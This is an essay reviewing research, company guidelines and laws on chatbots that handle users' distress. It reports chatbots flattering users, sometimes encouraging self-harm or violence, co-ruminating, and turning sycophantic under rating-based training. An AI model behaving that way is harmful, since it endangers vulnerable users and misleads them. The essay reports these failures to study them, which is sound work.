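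*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 chat messages from 19 users who had reported psychological harm, or whose families had reported it. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o. The researchers defined 28 labels for user and chatbot behaviours, such as expressing suicidal thoughts or claiming to be conscious, and had a language model apply them to every message. In a sample that people also labelled, the model agreed with the human majority 78% of the time.

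The chatbots often flattered these users. In 37.5% of their messages, they attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation, for example by telling someone that his idea could be worth billions. The paper gives the share of chatbot messages with any sign of sycophancy as over 80% in one place and over 70% in another. Both figures count summaries of what the user had just said as sycophancy, though any good listener might offer them. These summaries appeared in 36.3% of messages.

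Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots usually acknowledged the feeling (66.2%), and in slightly more than half of cases they discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help (56.4%). In 9.9% they encouraged or facilitated it. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. After the 82 messages about violence towards others, the chatbots encouraged the user in a third of cases. (Another passage says 17%, which looks like a slip, since that is the share in which they discouraged violence.)

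We can't tell from these logs how common such conversations are. Many came through a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and the researchers left out logs with no sign of delusion. They also had no comparison logs from contented users, who may receive just as much flattery. Some of the 19 people may have been falling ill anyway and brought their delusions to a chatbot that went along with them.

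Most of these users were also preoccupied with subjects like conscious machines and new theories of physics, which are very different from grief or a car crash. The study still gives reason to doubt that a chatbot will notice when a conversation is going badly, because these chatbots kept agreeing with people through thousands of messages, including people who were plainly getting worse.

### Co-rumination with simulated patients

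In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) looked more directly at what happens when a chatbot dwells on distress. They had chatbots act as therapists for 15 invented patients with alcohol problems. Another language model played the patients and repeatedly scored their feelings, such as hopelessness. Treatment lasted up to four weekly sessions, and between sessions the model playing the patient made up what had gone wrong that week.

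In one conversation, a patient compared depression to being trapped in a flooded mine, and Character.AI's "Psychologist" chatbot suggested moving sideways. When the patient replied that the rock was too smooth to hold, the chatbot suggested feeling along the wall. They continued the metaphor until the patient said there was no "me" left to do the feeling. Another patient's simulated thoughts included the line "This feels validating, but confirms my hopelessness." The researchers read the transcripts in which patients had broken down mentally and named co-rumination as the main cause.

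The totals below cover 30 courses of treatment for each condition. Two of the chatbots had instructions to use motivational interviewing, a counselling style that helps people find their own reasons to change.

| What the simulated patients used | Bad events between sessions | Episodes of severe mental deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, minimal instructions | 217 | 7 |
| Gemini, counselling instructions | 262 | 2 |
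| Character.AI "Psychologist" | 268 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, counselling instructions | 362 | 12 |
| Booklet about drinking | 489 | 4 |

The booklet is a real publication from a US government institute. It is hard to believe that reading it would lead to more than twice as many bad events as talking to ChatGPT. The figure more likely reflects how a language model depicts the week of someone with a drinking problem and nobody to talk to.

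The evidence against co-rumination is also weaker than it seems. The researchers read the transcripts quickly and read only those that had gone wrong, so we don't know how often the chatbots co-ruminated with patients who were fine. The patients were also language models, and one of the nine clinicians and students who checked the simulations for realism complained about a "metaphor argument" between the two AIs. A human patient would probably have tired of the mine metaphor much sooner. Tests like this are a good way to find failures that developers should look for, but they can't show how often those failures happen to people.

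*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) has the same problem. It reports 300 simulated conversations in which the same model played both user and chatbot. Paranoia on either side increased paranoia on the other, but the researchers had told some of the chatbots to reinforce it, so this feedback was partly built into the simulation.

A chatbot might feed rumination in real people simply by continuing to respond. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs as Oracles* that it will keep analysing a question that has no answer, such as whether a past decision was right, for as long as the user likes. They didn't measure whether this does any harm, which may depend on whether the user is brooding or reflecting.

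The closest data on real users are correlational. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, 237 of whom also donated their chats. Users sought emotional or social support in 80.3% of the donated sessions, although some of this was part of role-play. People who used chatbots mainly for companionship had lower well-being than others, especially if they disclosed a lot about themselves. Confiding in a chatbot may have made them unhappier, but unhappy people also have more to disclose, and those with fewer friends were more likely to want a companion.

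### Being handed a hotline

There is less evidence about chatbots that smooth over distress. Nobody seems to have published a large collection of chats in which people disclosed a death or an assault and the chatbot cheered them up or changed the subject. This may happen often without being documented, because someone who feels brushed off can just close the app, whereas someone whose mental state worsens over months of chatting leaves thousands of messages and sometimes files a lawsuit.

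The available evidence is users' complaints about safety messages. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) collects users' descriptions of chatbots that abruptly refused to continue or gave them the number of a crisis line. Users found this "awkward" and "arbitrary", and some felt rejected or said they had to "fight with AI to get empathy". The quotations appear to come from a 2024 study by Steven Siddals and colleagues, who interviewed only 19 people, most of them enthusiastic about chatbots overall. The complaints therefore show that a referral can hurt, but not how often it does.

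*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 chatbots in 2,550 scripted conversations in September 2026. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and refused outside help up to ten times, with replies such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." The user then asked to talk about something else and sent ten messages about medieval history.

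Every chatbot recommended outside help, nearly always in its first reply, but they differed in how long they kept recommending it when the user refused. Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals, while Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after the first. The chatbots that stopped sooner more often presented themselves as the user's support. An earlier model, Claude Opus 5, replied to one refusal with "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere," though it also asked whether the user was safe.

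A person who has refused a suggestion nine times is unlikely to accept it the next time, but a chatbot that offers itself instead may make it easier for the person not to tell anyone else. A friend would probably ask what was putting the person off, but only 2% of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help did so. The test used fixed scripts and models without the extra instructions that consumer apps often add, so real conversations may go better or worse. Nobody has yet tested which approach makes people more likely to get help.

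Here it was the user who wanted to change the subject. In about half of the conversations (53.6%), the chatbot still brought up outside help again while they talked about history. It was much more likely to do so if the user had expressed an intention to act. That seems sensible, because cheerful talk about history after such a disclosure isn't good evidence that the danger has passed.

### What users say

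Most people who use chatbots for emotional support say the chatbots help. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems, about half of whom had thought about suicide or wished they were dead in the past year. Three quarters (74.8%) often found their chats helpful, and 3.0% often found them harmful. The most common reason for turning to a chatbot was not wanting to burden or worry another person. The researchers recruited only people who had used AI for support in the past year, so the sample excludes anyone who tried it and gave up before then.

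Of the respondents who had received a referral, 97.9% thought chatbots should suggest professional or crisis support. Their top-ranked reply to a disclosure of suicidal thoughts was to acknowledge the person and then show crisis resources, ahead of showing the resources immediately. This fits the complaints about hotlines, which may be mainly about getting a phone number instead of a reply. However, the people at greatest risk were the least keen on referrals and on being handed over to a human.

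People whose chatbot had referred them to a professional were not clearly more likely to have contacted one (odds ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.86). But people whose chatbot had suggested talking to a friend, relative or peer were more likely to have contacted someone they trusted (odds ratio 2.00, 1.34 to 3.49). The suggestion may have prompted them to do so, or chatbots may make it more often to people who mention having friends.

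Repetitive or generic replies were linked with worse outcomes almost as strongly as sycophantic ones. A bland reply can make someone in distress feel politely ignored. The link could also arise partly because people who already felt bad remembered more of the bad replies.

Interviews give a better idea of what users will accept from a chatbot. In *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in Britain who had mental health conditions and used chatbots for support. The participants found chatbots useful for everyday worries and loneliness, but wanted a human for a crisis or severe trauma. One man called being reminded of what he was achieving "a good morale booster". A woman said she never came away feeling more positive, only "neutral", because changing how she felt was up to her. Another woman found it very helpful when a chatbot told her to ring her doctor.

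One man said that a therapist can return to a subject when the time is right, but ChatGPT can't. This is one way that following the user's lead could become avoidance. If the woman in the car crash tells a therapist she would rather not discuss it, the therapist can drop the subject and try again in two weeks, but a chatbot that always follows her lead may never mention it again.

*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 Americans who had used AI during a mental health crisis. They turned to it partly because they couldn't reach a professional and partly because they feared burdening others. The researchers also interviewed 16 mental health experts, who stressed the importance of human contact. The researchers concluded that a chatbot should make people more ready to seek that contact. The users' accounts suggest that telling people to seek it isn't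 always enough.

### What companies have published

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this is roughly 1.2 million people a week. Anthropic reported the same year that 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot, Claude, were "affective", meaning people wanted things like emotional support, advice or companionship.

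Companies produce such figures by having software classify conversations, which is hard to do well. When Moore and colleagues checked their own language model's labels by hand, they confirmed 69 of the 81 messages it had marked as suicidal, but only 82 of the 133 it had marked as violent. Software may also miss people who hint at suicide without naming it. Even a perfect count would not show whether the conversations helped.

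Anthropic compared the tone of users' messages at the beginning and end of supportive conversations and found that the later messages tended to be slightly more positive. The company cautioned that it had measured the language people used in a single conversation, not their emotional state or any lasting benefit.

That caution is right, because many users would sound better after half an hour whatever the chatbot said, and people tend to thank it before they leave. If the woman begins with "I keep seeing the headlights" and ends with "ok thanks, that helps, night", her tone has improved a great deal, but she may still lie awake seeing the headlights. A brighter tone is some evidence that most of these chats don't upset people, but very weak evidence that anyone was better off the next day. In the month-long British experiment, friendlier models improved people's mood after a chat without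 improving their emotional health.

Users' ratings are no better a guide to lasting benefit, as Dohnány and colleagues argue. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The company said a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. It also said the updated model had validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and reinforced negative emotions. Training a model to please people therefore doesn't always make its replies cheerful, because an angry user may give a thumbs-up to a reply that makes him angrier.

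### Photo apps that choose what people remember

Social media and photo apps had a simpler version of this problem years earlier. The web designer Eric Meyer described a case in "Inadvertent Algorithmic Cruelty", a blog post he published on Christmas Eve 2014. His daughter Rebecca had died that June, on her sixth birthday. Facebook was encouraging people to share an album of their year, and although Meyer had avoided making one, a preview appeared in his feed. It showed Rebecca's face surrounded by drawings of people dancing at a party, with a message that this was what his year had looked like.

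Meyer didn't think anyone had meant to hurt him. The feature suited most people, whose year had been reasonably good, but nobody had planned for the rest. He suggested that Facebook ask people whether they wanted a preview before showing them one. He didn't ask it to hide pictures of Rebecca from him permanently.

Companies have since added filters. Facebook's On This Day, which began showing users their old posts in 2015, let them block particular people and dates. Google Photos offered similar controls when it introduced its own version in 2019, and Apple's Photos app lets users ask to see someone less often. These controls leave the decision to users, but users have to know the controls exist and may look for them only after a picture has upset them.

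Facebook also said in 2019 that it was using AI to stop the profiles of people who had died from appearing in places like birthday reminders. This spares grieving friends from changing any settings. But it relies on software to predict what will hurt, and some friends might have wanted the reminder.

None of these companies seems to have published a trial of whether its filters make people feel better. Two academic studies tested what happens when people look back at bad events as well as good ones. In 2013, Ellen Isaacs and colleagues reported on Echo, a phone app for recording everyday experiences and reflecting on them later. Its 44 users made more than 12,000 recordings and reflections, and their well-being improved on four measures. If that result holds, an app that hid every bad day might remove something useful. But these users chose what to record, and an argument at work is much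 easier to revisit than the death of a child.

In 2016, Artie Konrad and colleagues tested software that chose memories according to people's moods. For a month, 128 people reported how they felt and then wrote about a good or bad memory. Recalling a good memory in a bad mood, or a bad one in a good mood, brought people closer to neutral but made no difference to their overall well-being. A photo app could therefore cheer up someone in a bad mood by picking the right picture, but this study gives no reason to expect that person to be happier at the end of the month.

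### Chatbots with long memories

The same choice about what to bring up arises for AI companions, which have much more material to draw on. Users often want them to remember. One of Varadarajan's respondents said that ChatGPT often forgot what they had told it, "and then they feel worse too," as the researchers paraphrased it. Explaining a bereavement again from the beginning is unpleasant, and forgetting also makes replies more generic. Some users whose logs Moore's team studied worked hard to keep chatbots from forgetting. One got a chatbot to write a message describing its own personality, then pasted it into new conversations to bring the same character back.

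A chatbot's memory also has drawbacks. *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (Liu and Ishfaq, 2026) cites research suggesting that such memory encourages people to keep disclosing things about themselves. That might be good for someone who has been silent for years but bad for someone who already talks to little besides the chatbot. Several of Purohit and Heuer's interviewees liked being remembered but wanted some control over it. One said he would want to choose what the chatbot kept, "not everything".

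That would be harder to arrange than blocking a date in a photo app. A photo of the junction stays the same, but a chatbot may store its own summary of what the woman said, such as "anxious about driving", and use it to shape later replies. If she has been driving happily for months, the note is out of date, and a chatbot that keeps offering her quieter routes would be helping her avoid something she no longer fears. If she deletes the note, the chatbot may suggest a road trip on the anniversary of the crash. Researchers could randomly assign people to a chatbot that remembers painful disclosures, one that forgets them, or one that asks before storing them. They would need to follow people for months, since a bad choice of what to remember might do no harm until the subject came up again.

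## Proposed training goals and rules for AI that affects mood

What a developer rewards in training largely determines whether a chatbot keeps discussing a painful subject or changes it. Researchers have proposed different rewards, and some companies and governments have written rules about how chatbots may affect people's feelings.

### How training on preferences rewards comfort

A language model first learns to continue text, and at that stage it might answer the woman in the car crash in hundreds of ways. To narrow these down, the developer has the model write two replies to the same message and asks a rater to pick the better one. Suppose one reply soothes her and the other asks what she keeps thinking about. The rater chooses within a minute or so and does not find out how she slept afterward.

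The developer then trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict raters' choices. It gives each reply a score, and the gap between two scores gives the prediction:

chance that raters prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

If raters prefer the soothing reply 70% of the time, its score has to be about 0.85 higher than the other's. Finally, the developer trains the chatbot to write replies that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before. In the standard version of this method, the ideal result is:

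new odds of soothing = old odds × e^(score gap / β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. If the chatbot originally soothed people half the time and β is 0.2 (a value chosen for illustration), training on the raters' fairly mild preference raises the odds of soothing to about 69 to 1, so the chatbot soothes them 99% of the time.

Better raters would help a little. A clinical psychologist might prefer the question to the soothing reply, but would still have to guess what happened to the woman afterwards.

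### Why later outcomes rarely reach the training signal

Anderson and colleagues call this a credit-assignment problem. If the woman is driving again a month later, the developer can't tell which of her 200 messages with the chatbot helped, or whether any did, since many people recover without help.

Random assignment could answer the question, but slowly. Suppose asking about the crash beats soothing by 0.1 standard deviations after a month. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a developer would need about 1,600 people in each group to answer a follow-up survey. The same people could produce thousands of preference ratings in an afternoon, so training tends to use the ratings.

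Companies also have commercial reasons not to look further ahead. Anderson's group point out that usage-based pricing and retention targets reward continued use, even when someone would be better off talking to the chatbot less.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a man has put off a difficult conversation with his brother for months. In this example, with invented numbers, a soothing reply raises his mood by 10 points today and has no effect after that. A probing reply, which asks what he is afraid his brother will say, lowers his mood by 3 points today but adds 1 point a day for the next 30 days because he finally makes the call.

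Soothing: 10 + 0 = 10

Probing: −3 + 30 × 1 = 27

A developer who rewards only today's mood will train the chatbot to soothe him, because soothing scores 10 today and probing scores −3. Rewarding the total over the whole month will train it to probe instead. But if each day counts for 10% less than the day before, the 30 later points are worth only about 8.6 today, so probing totals 5.6 and the training favors soothing again.

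Suppose the woman sends the message the day after her crash. Probing may still lower her score by 3 points today, but the trials of early debriefing give no reason to expect a later gain. Over the month, soothing then scores 10 and probing scores −3, so soothing scores higher under both the one-day goal and the month-long goal.

The longer horizon leads to the right choice in both cases only if the chatbot can tell them apart. Either person could write "I can't stop thinking about it." If 60% of the people who send that message are like the man and 40% are like the woman, probing gains an average of 0.6 × 30 − 3 = 15 points, which is still more than the 10 points from not probing. A chatbot trained on that average would question everybody, including the woman. With these numbers, probing is better on average whenever the chance that the person is like the man is above 43%. Asking when the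 event happened could help the chatbot estimate that chance, and could be worth more than a longer follow-up.

### Four cases for testing a proposal

A useful proposal should work well in more than one kind of situation. In the first test case, fresh trauma, the woman writes to a chatbot the day after the crash, when there is little reason to press her for details. In the case of lasting flashbacks, she writes three months later with PTSD, and it may help her most to learn that effective treatments exist, even though they involve the memory she avoids.

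A man has asked a chatbot every night for six weeks why his girlfriend left. Another hour on the same question is unlikely to help him. A woman is upset because her insurer wrongly refused her claim. Her stress is controllable because she can appeal, so feeling calmer could leave her worse off if it stops her from appealing.

### A mode trained for long-term well-being

Anderson's group want companies to offer an optional mode in which the user picks a role for the chatbot. A "concierge" does what the user asks, a "collaborator" thinks the problem through with them, and a "coach" challenges them when it matters.

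They suggest three ways to train such a mode. The most expensive is to compare whole conversations by whether people later regretted how things turned out. A developer could instead train a model to predict the eventual outcome from the first part of a conversation, and use its predictions as rewards. The cheapest is to score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty. Researchers would first have to check that replies with those features lead to better outcomes.

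The paper's example is close to the breakup case. Someone keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest who sends mixed signals, and the chatbot answers that the other person is probably just busy. That is reasonable to say once. If the chatbot says it for weeks, the user may put off facing the obvious, but no single reply looks bad enough for a rater to mark down.

One objection is that following up with people for weeks would mean collecting intimate information about them. Anderson's group answers that companies should collect as little as possible, and only from people who agree. Another objection is that developers could fix the problem with better menus and instructions, without changing the training. The group replies that such fixes would keep working against what the model had learned to do. That seems right, though instructions are much quicker to change when they turn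 out to be wrong.

The most serious objection is paternalism, since somebody has to decide what counts as doing well. The group would let users choose the role, hear a short reason whenever the chatbot disagrees with them, and overrule it, but admits that defaults and labels can still steer people. These safeguards answer the objection well, but they limit what the mode can achieve. Avoidance is a symptom of PTSD, so the woman with flashbacks may be especially likely to switch the mode off. The mode would suit the insurance claim better, because she already wants the money and a follow-up could ask whether she got it.

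### Scoring whether a chatbot stays with a feeling

*CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) scores conversations for some of the features that a well-being mode might reward. In it, 28 models talked to 500 simulated users in both Chinese and English, for 20 turns each, and other language models graded ten skills from 1 to 10.

Most tests of this kind give one score for empathy or warmth. *CompanionBench* gives separate scores for "holding ambiguity", "emotion regulation" and "calibrated challenge". Holding ambiguity means staying with an uncertain or painful feeling without rushing to fix it. Emotion regulation means helping to change the feeling, for example through reappraisal or soothing. Calibrated challenge means disagreeing with someone after acknowledging how they feel. A chatbot that answered every upset user with "try to look on the bright side" could therefore sound warm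 but score low on holding ambiguity.

Models' scores for holding ambiguity ranged widely, from about 3 to 8.6. Even the best models were relatively weak at emotion regulation and challenge. GPT-4o, which was used in several of the experiments on AI and well-being, ranked second from last overall in both languages, so the results of those experiments may not apply to newer models.

The simulated users revealed more when a model listened well, and they withdrew when it judged, lectured or rushed them. After adjusting for other skills, Liu and colleagues found that models better at tolerating ambiguity drew out deeper disclosures, while models that challenged more drew out shallower ones. The researchers had designed the simulated users to react in roughly this way, which weakens this evidence. Deep disclosure was also rare in the real conversations they used for training (2.28% of turns), so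 they had to invent much of it.

Deeper disclosure isn't a benefit in itself, either. People who declined to write about September 11 did no worse than those who wrote. Liu and colleagues suggest using their scores to train models, but a developer who rewarded disclosure could train a chatbot to be very good at getting the woman to describe the crash on the first day.

The test also doesn't separately score how well a model chooses between skills. Graders have "regulatory flexibility" on their checklist under emotion regulation, but they don't score the items individually. A model could be good at both staying with feelings and changing them, and still choose the wrong one in all four test cases.

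A simpler idea is to limit how long a chatbot keeps sympathising. *TherapyProbe* (Chandra, Navneet and Zhang, 2026) had simulated patients talk to three mental health chatbots and used a search program to look for conversations that went wrong. The search found 67, in six categories. In the largest category, with 19 conversations, the chatbot kept validating the patient's feelings without offering another way to see things or cope with them. In the typical pattern, the patient was more hopeless after 12 to 15 turns than at the start.

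The researchers recommend that chatbots offer a new perspective or a way of coping after a set number of validating replies. This might help the man who keeps asking why his girlfriend left. But the woman could get a cheerful reinterpretation the day after the crash just because the chatbot had already given her five validating replies. The program also searched for failures, so the study can't show how often ordinary users encounter them.

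### Losing one's own emotional responses

Some of the harm from managing a person's mood might never appear in a mood score. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) defines "affective safety" as protection against risks that arise because people have emotions. Under this definition, a system is unsafe if, in normal use, it harms people by tracking or influencing their emotions.

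One such harm is "affective self-alienation", in which a person's emotional responses gradually come to reflect what a system has reinforced instead of her own history and values. Suppose the woman was looking at her phone when she crashed, and a chatbot reassures her every time she brings it up. After six months she no longer feels uneasy about it. She may not notice this change, because unease is part of what would have alerted her that something was wrong.

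This is similar to Erler's objection to Elisabeth's memory drug, except that Elisabeth knew what she was taking. The harm is hard to recognise. Ifländer and colleagues count it as harm even if the person doesn't see it that way, so her saying that she is happy doesn't rule it out. But recovering from PTSD or being in a long marriage also changes a person's emotional responses, and a developer would need some way to tell such changes from harmful ones. One option is to ask people at the start what they want to go on caring about and ask again months later. The first answer matters because research on post-traumatic growth shows that people are bad at remembering what they used to be like.

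### Limits on shaping what people want

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will change what people want, and ask which changes to allow. They divide preferences into layers, from momentary wants through practical goals to identity and values. A system could try to improve the user's well-being, but only if it kept the conflict between these layers below a limit:

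conflict today + γ × conflict tomorrow + γ² × conflict the day after + … ≤ limit

The number γ is at most 1, and a smaller value makes later conflict count for less. The woman is in conflict if she wants to stay home but also wants to be someone who visits her sister every week.

This limit could block recovery while allowing avoidance. Suppose, using invented numbers, that learning to drive again means 30 days of conflict at 3 points a day, or 90 points if γ is 1. If the woman instead decides that she isn't a driver any more, the conflict might disappear at once, so a limit of 50 would allow only the avoidance. Kanwal and Tran want practical goals to give way to deeper values, but this formula adds up the conflict without recording which gave way.

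They also propose "reflective endorsement", meaning the person shouldn't regret the outcome in hindsight. This works well for the breakup, because the man may wish the chatbot had interrupted him in the second week. It works less well when the chatbot has changed the person's views. If it has persuaded the woman that driving isn't worth the stress, she may be content with the outcome. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation and false beliefs, which could catch such cases if someone can measure them.

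### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is its formal framework for how its models should behave, according to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Since October 2025, the Spec has included a section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the chatbot. Under the Spec, a model discussing self-harm should be supportive, not change the subject, and point to crisis services where there is a risk.

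For less extreme distress, the guidance is more general. OpenAI said when presenting the February 2025 version that models should avoid steering users with an agenda, but should work out what the user is trying to achieve and give critical feedback. This would help the woman deal with her insurer, because her goal is clear. It helps less when she has flashbacks and says she'd rather not talk about the crash, because following her lead and serving her longer-term goals could require different replies. Developers and users can also override most of the guidelines, so a companion app built on an OpenAI model may behave quite differently from ChatGPT.

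*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's equivalent for its model Claude, says Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is. It accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection", which is close to Kanwal and Tran's test and has the same weakness. If someone turns to Claude for emotional support, Claude can give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of help. The constitution warns against flattery and enabling unhealthy patterns, but also against moralising and paternalism.

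Its defaults let users ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help with personal struggles if there are no signs of risk. This makes sense for the man with the breakup, who may be sick of hearing about therapists. But a woman with PTSD who has flashbacks and no thoughts of suicide could turn off the suggestion most likely to help her.

Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and only testing can show whether they do. In a post on users' well-being, Anthropic reports testing its models for sycophancy and for how they handle suicide and self-harm. Those are good places to start, but a model could pass both kinds of test and still help someone avoid a traumatic memory for a year.

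### Laws on companion chatbots

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires operators to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. Operators must also tell users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours if it continues, that they aren't talking to a human.

Since January 2026, California's SB 243 has required chatbot operators to have procedures for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and to disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think it is human. Every three hours, operators must also remind users they know are minors to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. An early version of the bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep people coming back, but legislators removed that provision.

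Neither law has much bearing on the four test cases unless the person mentions suicide or self-harm. In *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026), a comparison of American and Chinese rules, the Fudan University researcher Xin Yanyan argues that American law treats AI as a neutral tool, lets users decide how close to get to it, and intervenes only in extreme cases. This keeps the state from deciding how people should grieve, but it relies on companies to handle all milder cases.

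China has gone much further with its measures on human-like AI services, which have been in force since 15 July 2026. They apply to services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists the main duties. Providers may not cater to users so much that the users become dependent and their real relationships suffer, or offer virtual partners or relatives to minors. Fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000).

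A full Japanese translation, City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), shows that one article applies directly to what developers optimise. Providers may not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. A company that rewards a model for keeping lonely people talking might break this rule even if each reply is harmless. (Latham & Watkins list a reminder every two hours among the measures for users who show signs of dependence, but in the translated text it applies to everyone who uses the service continuously.)

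Another article requires a kind of dampening. If a provider notices that a user's emotions have become extreme, it must promptly generate content that calms the user and encourages them to seek help. Calming someone is reasonable on the night after a crash, but patients in trauma-focused therapy often become very upset as they describe what happened, and the veterans who took a sedative before such sessions did worse. If a Chinese company built a chatbot to support that kind of treatment, the rule might require it to interrupt at the worst moment. The other part of the rule, encouraging users to seek help, is what someone with untreated PTSD needs.

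The measures give extra protection to minors and elderly people. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026), Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin argue that age alone is too simple a way to identify vulnerable users and propose considering mental state as well. That would fit the test cases better, since the woman is the same age in every case that involves her. But it would also require companies to assess users' mental health, which would lead to errors and a loss of privacy.

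Rules against dependence can hurt people who are already dependent. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) reports that on the day the rules took effect, China's two largest AI platforms shut down the custom characters that millions of users had built relationships with. The platforms had given ten days' notice. In the month-long British experiment, people became sadder about losing their chatbot as the end approached, and many of the Chinese users had presumably been attached for much longer.

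The table applies the main goals and rules to the four cases. None of these goals or rules directly requires a developer to check whether its chatbot can tell the cases apart.

| Goal or rule | Fresh trauma | Lasting flashbacks | Brooding over a breakup | Fixable problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of single replies | Favours comfort, probably harmless for a night | Favours avoiding the memory | Favours whatever feels good, including more brooding | Favours calm, even if she never appeals |
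| Optional well-being mode | Risky if the "coach" presses her | Could lead her to treatment if she leaves it on | Good fit | Good fit |
| *CompanionBench* scores | Favour patience, but also disclosure | Don't measure whether she gets treatment | Favour gentle challenge | Favour helping her change the situation |
| Limits on shaping preferences | Little guidance | May allow avoidance she has come to accept | Good fit if he later regrets the brooding | Could detect that calm conflicts with her goal |
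| OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules | Broadly suitable | Suggest help, but she can ask Claude to stop | Discourage flattery and reliance | Support honest feedback |
| New York and California law | Little effect without signs of self-harm | Little effect without signs of self-harm | Little effect beyond reminders | Little effect |
| Chinese measures | Calming content if emotions are extreme | Encourage help, but might interrupt treatment | Warn about dependence and time spent | Require help if the financial loss is major |
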